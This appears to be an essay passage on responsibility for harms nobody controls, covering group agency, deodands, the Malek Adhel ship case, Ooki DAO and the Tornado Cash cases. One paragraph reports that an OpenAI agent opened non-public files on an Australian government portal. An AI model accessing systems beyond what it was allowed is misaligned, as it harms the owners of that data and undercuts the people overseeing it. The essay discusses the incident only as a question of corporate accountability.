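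It would often be right to blame the directors for not saying so, or to blame whoever designed a procedure without a final vote. But each director may have had good reason to trust two colleagues who disagreed with her, and the person who designed the procedure may have retired long ago, after it had worked safely for years. The company still exists, and it can compensate the victims, apologise and add a final vote. Pettit also warns that if we held only individuals responsible, people could arrange their organisations so that nobody was ever to blame.

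The opposite worry is that members will use the group to avoid blame. Pettit answers that the group's responsibility adds to theirs. Its members may still have to answer for how they designed it, for going along with its decisions, or for what they did on its behalf. An engineer who faked the brake test is guilty whatever the company did. In practice, though, a court may find it easier to fine the company than to work out which manager was at fault. Shareholders and customers who knew nothing can then bear the cost, and since a company can't go to prison, Danaher's retribution gap may remain.

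Some groups have no procedures and can't make decisions. In 1970 Virginia Held imagined strangers in an underground carriage who watch one passenger beat and strangle another. None of them could stop him alone, but a few together could do so easily. Held argued that they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves. If so, people can sometimes be to blame because nobody was in charge. It is harder to blame the buyers and sellers in a market this way, since millions of people can't organise themselves as easily as a few passengers can.

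A company may also have to answer for something that nobody in it ordered. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI answered for its response to the incident at a parliamentary hearing. A company can answer for its response without admitting blame for the original act or having had control over it. Even if the company couldn't have foreseen what its program would do, it can still owe people an explanation of what it did once it found out.

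## How courts have treated things that nobody controls

OpenAI could answer to a parliament because it has an address and employees who can attend a hearing. Someone who wants to sue over a harm also needs a defendant, but the person in control may have fled, may be impossible to name, or may never have existed. A judge, unlike a philosopher, has to either let such a case go ahead or dismiss it. One old solution was to sue the thing that did the damage.

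### A guilty cart and a guilty ship

In medieval England, a thing that caused someone's death became a deodand, from the Latin for something that must be given to God. The Crown took the thing or, more often, made the owner pay what a jury thought it was worth. According to William Blackstone, who wrote the standard 18th-century commentary on English law, the Crown took only the wheel if a man died by falling from the wheel of a standing cart, but took the whole cart and its load if the cart was moving and ran over him.

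Blackstone's reason for treating a moving cart differently from a standing one was that the weight of the moving cart and its load made the injury worse, so the distinction need not mean that people thought a moving cart was more of an agent. Later juries used deodands against railway companies. On Christmas Eve 1841, a train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, and nine passengers died. The jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its trucks, presumably because it wanted the railway to pay, not because it blamed the engine. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, in the same year, gave families the right to sue when someone's fault had killed a relative.

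Courts treated ships in a similar way in maritime cases. The best-known American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), also called *Harmony v. United States*. The brig left New York for Guaymas, Mexico, in June 1840 under Captain Joseph Nunez. According to the first mate, Nunez forgot to wind the ship's chronometer, so he fired a blank at a British ship and had its crew bring theirs over. He then stopped several more ships, sometimes with loaded guns. He asked one for lamp oil, although he had a year's supply. He charged a Portuguese captain twenty dollars for the shot he had fired at him, and his men came back with a dog and a jar of sweetmeats. When the brig reached Brazil, the crew told the American consul, and a US warship seized it.

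An 1819 law let courts condemn any armed vessel whose crew had attempted a piratical attack. In one case under this law, the government admitted that the ship's owners, a New York firm, had neither planned nor authorised what its captain, Nunez, did. The Supreme Court let the government take the ship anyway. Justice Joseph Story wrote that in such cases the vessel is "treated as the offender", whatever its owner did.

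Story didn't have to believe that the ship was an agent. He quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" and said that a ship acts through its master and crew. When Story considered whether the attacks were malicious, he examined Nunez's motives. He blamed the ship because he thought that taking it was the only adequate way to suppress such offences or compensate the victims. A captain can run away and an owner may live abroad, but officials can seize a ship in harbour and sell it.

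The owners got their cargo back, because the 1819 law didn't mention cargo and Story saw no policy reason to punish innocent people further. But they still lost their ship because of what somebody else had done. Story justified this by saying that an owner implicitly accepts the risk. That is easier to defend when a firm chose its captain than when its ship was stolen.

Everyone knew who controlled the *Malek Adhel*, but treating the ship as the offender let the court take it without first convicting Nunez or finding the owners at fault.

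### An organisation with no address

In 2019 bZeroX, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, began running software that let people bet on the prices of virtual currencies, partly with borrowed money. The software ran on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers update together). The company held "administrator keys" that let it change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds.

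In August 2021 the company handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Its members, who could remain anonymous, were the holders of certain digital tokens, and they voted on how to use the keys. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading, alleged that the founders had made the change to put the business beyond the reach of the law.

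On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and their company for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an unregistered exchange. According to Skadden's *CFTC Settles Claims* (2022), the settlement made the founders personally liable as members of the DAO.

A plaintiff has to deliver court papers to the defendant, and Ooki DAO had no office and no named officers. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. In October, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this method of delivery. Two advocacy groups and two investment firms asked the judge, William Orrick, to reconsider. They argued that the DAO was a technology and not an entity, so suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable.

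Orrick, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected this argument in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued the company for how it used the keys, and that the keys had passed to the token holders. Under California law, two or more people form an unincorporated association if they join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Courts also ask whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires the court to recognise the group.

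Orrick thought the token holders met this test, at least on the facts the CFTC alleged. Anyone who didn't want the power to vote could have sold their tokens, so the members had consented. Their common purpose was to govern the DAO, and even members who voted against a proposal or never voted shared it. As for fairness, the exchange was unregistered, and "someone must be responsible".

The token holders could have voted to suspend trading but hadn't. This gave Orrick a better reason to hold the group responsible than the need to blame somebody, since not every harm has someone responsible for it.

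Orrick also had good evidence that the DAO knew about the lawsuit, because its members had discussed the case in the forum and voted on how to respond. That made it hard to maintain that the DAO couldn't receive a lawsuit. To be safe, he had already told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner too, because he had learned at a hearing that they still held tokens (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause*, 2022).

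One of the advocacy groups suggested that the founders could count as the DAO's agents, in the legal sense of people who act on its behalf. Orrick replied that calling any individual the DAO's officer or agent seemed to defeat its decentralised structure. He also noted that nobody claimed a single token holder could control its treasury. He therefore treated the DAO as a defendant without finding that any one person controlled it. However, the members controlled the software together, even if nobody could name them all.

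The DAO never appeared in court, so Orrick entered a default judgment against it in June 2023. In a default judgment, the court accepts the plaintiff's properly stated facts as true, so the CFTC's account was never tested at trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) banned the DAO from further violations and imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. Orrick also ordered the removal of the DAO's website, remarking that this might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

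### Software that nobody can own

The developers of Tornado Cash gave up more control than the founders of bZeroX did. Anyone can trace payments on Ethereum, but Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which hides where money came from. Users pay equal sums into a shared pool. Each can later withdraw the money to a new address by proving that they know a secret, without revealing which deposit was theirs. At first the developers could change the programs that run the pool. They permanently gave up that ability in 2020, so nobody can now change the programs or remove them from the blockchain.

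Some people used the mixer for ordinary privacy, but thieves used it too, including hackers working for North Korea. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it. As Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) recounts, six users sued and lost, then appealed. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit decided in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

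1. The Treasury was relying on a law that lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. So it could block the programs only if they were property.
2. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of a law. The Fifth Circuit therefore gave "property" its ordinary meaning, which Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* reports as something "capable of being owned".
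3. An owner can keep other people out. But no one can control these programs or exclude anyone from using them, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains. According to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), this meant that nobody could own them, including the people who created them.
4. The Treasury's own rules count contracts and services as property. Programs of this kind are called "smart contracts", but BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) reports that the court found them to be neither. A contract needs at least two parties who agree to something, and the court thought the programs were more like a tool for providing a service than a service.

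The court concluded that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. It accepted that criminals misused the programs but left it to Congress to change the law.

A lack of control doesn't normally end ownership. A space probe that can no longer receive commands still belongs to the agency that launched it, and a runaway horse still belongs to its rider. A thing that has no owner can also still be capable of being owned, as a wild fox is, because someone could catch it and keep it. The Tornado Cash programs differ from all three because nobody could ever keep others from using them. The ruling depends on that unusual fact, so it doesn't imply that everything nobody controls is ownerless.

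This also explains why the Treasury couldn't do to the software what the courts had done to the *Malek Adhel*. The navy could bring the brig to port and the government could sell it, but nobody could seize the programs or switch them off. They kept running throughout the sanctions, and the Treasury could only threaten people who used them.

Tornado Cash also had a DAO, and the Treasury argued that the developers and the DAO together made up an entity it could sanction. Since the programs weren't property, the court could decide the case without settling what kind of entity, if any, was behind them. BCLP point out that many DAOs keep some control over their software, and that the ruling probably wouldn't protect those DAOs. Ooki DAO's software had administrator keys, so it would have been much easier to treat as property.

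The judges also didn't have to decide whether the programs were machines or agents. A program with no owner can still be a machine. These programs would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, but so would many programs that have owners.

### The people who wrote it

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. By then prosecutors had charged the program's developers.

A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. The judges held that he and his partners were responsible for how Tornado Cash worked because it worked as they had built it. Pertsev appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions.

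In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Roman Storm on those two charges, starting between 5 and 12 October. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that Storm had also asked the judge to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence. American prosecutors charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, in 2023, but had not arrested him.

Storm complained that he faced up to 40 years in prison "For a protocol I don't control", as quoted in CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. He can't alter the core programs, but conspiracy is about what people agree to do. Prosecutors alleged that he knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion and kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury had sanctioned it. If that is true, it doesn't help him that the code was beyond his control.

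His supporters argue more convincingly that programmers shouldn't be responsible for how strangers use what they publish. A locksmith who writes a book about picking locks isn't responsible for every burglar who reads it. Whether Storm is more like the locksmith or the man with the bull depends on what he knew, what he intended and what he continued to do. A jury can consider all of this without deciding who controls the programs now.

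### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties, and it can usually sue and be sued. The law that the CFTC used against Ooki DAO defines "person" to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. A trust is an arrangement in which someone looks after property for someone else's benefit. Nobody thinks such an arrangement has beliefs or could regret breaking the rules.

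Orrick also didn't ask whether Ooki DAO had a mind when he decided that it could be sued. He asked whether its members shared a purpose and a name, and whether recognising the group would be fair to other people. There is some evidence that the DAO was an agent in List and Pettit's sense, since its members voted to rename it and to compensate users who had lost money in thefts. But Orrick could have reached the same result about a group too divided to agree on anything.

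California's treatment of street gangs shows that a group may look like an agent and still not count as an association in law. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited cases in which courts had refused to treat gangs as unincorporated associations. A gang may have leaders, plans and strict discipline, which would give it a better claim to be a group agent than scattered token holders have. It fails the legal test because its members have no common *lawful* purpose. Orrick found the comparison unhelpful, because running an exchange is lawful if the people who run it follow the regulations.

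Legislatures can also make legal persons out of things that nobody considers agents. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament declared the Whanganui River a legal person, and two human guardians act in its name. Parliament wanted to protect the river and settle a long-standing claim by the Māori people who live along it. It could let the river be represented in court without deciding whether a river can want anything.

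Judges have also made the opposite mistake, treating people as property, with far worse results. When the *Malek Adhel* case came to court in Baltimore, Maryland law let one person own and sell another. Yet the same courts would try an enslaved woman for a crime, and so treated her as someone who could answer for what she did. She was a person in both Locke's sense and Frankfurt's, whether or not any court recognised it.
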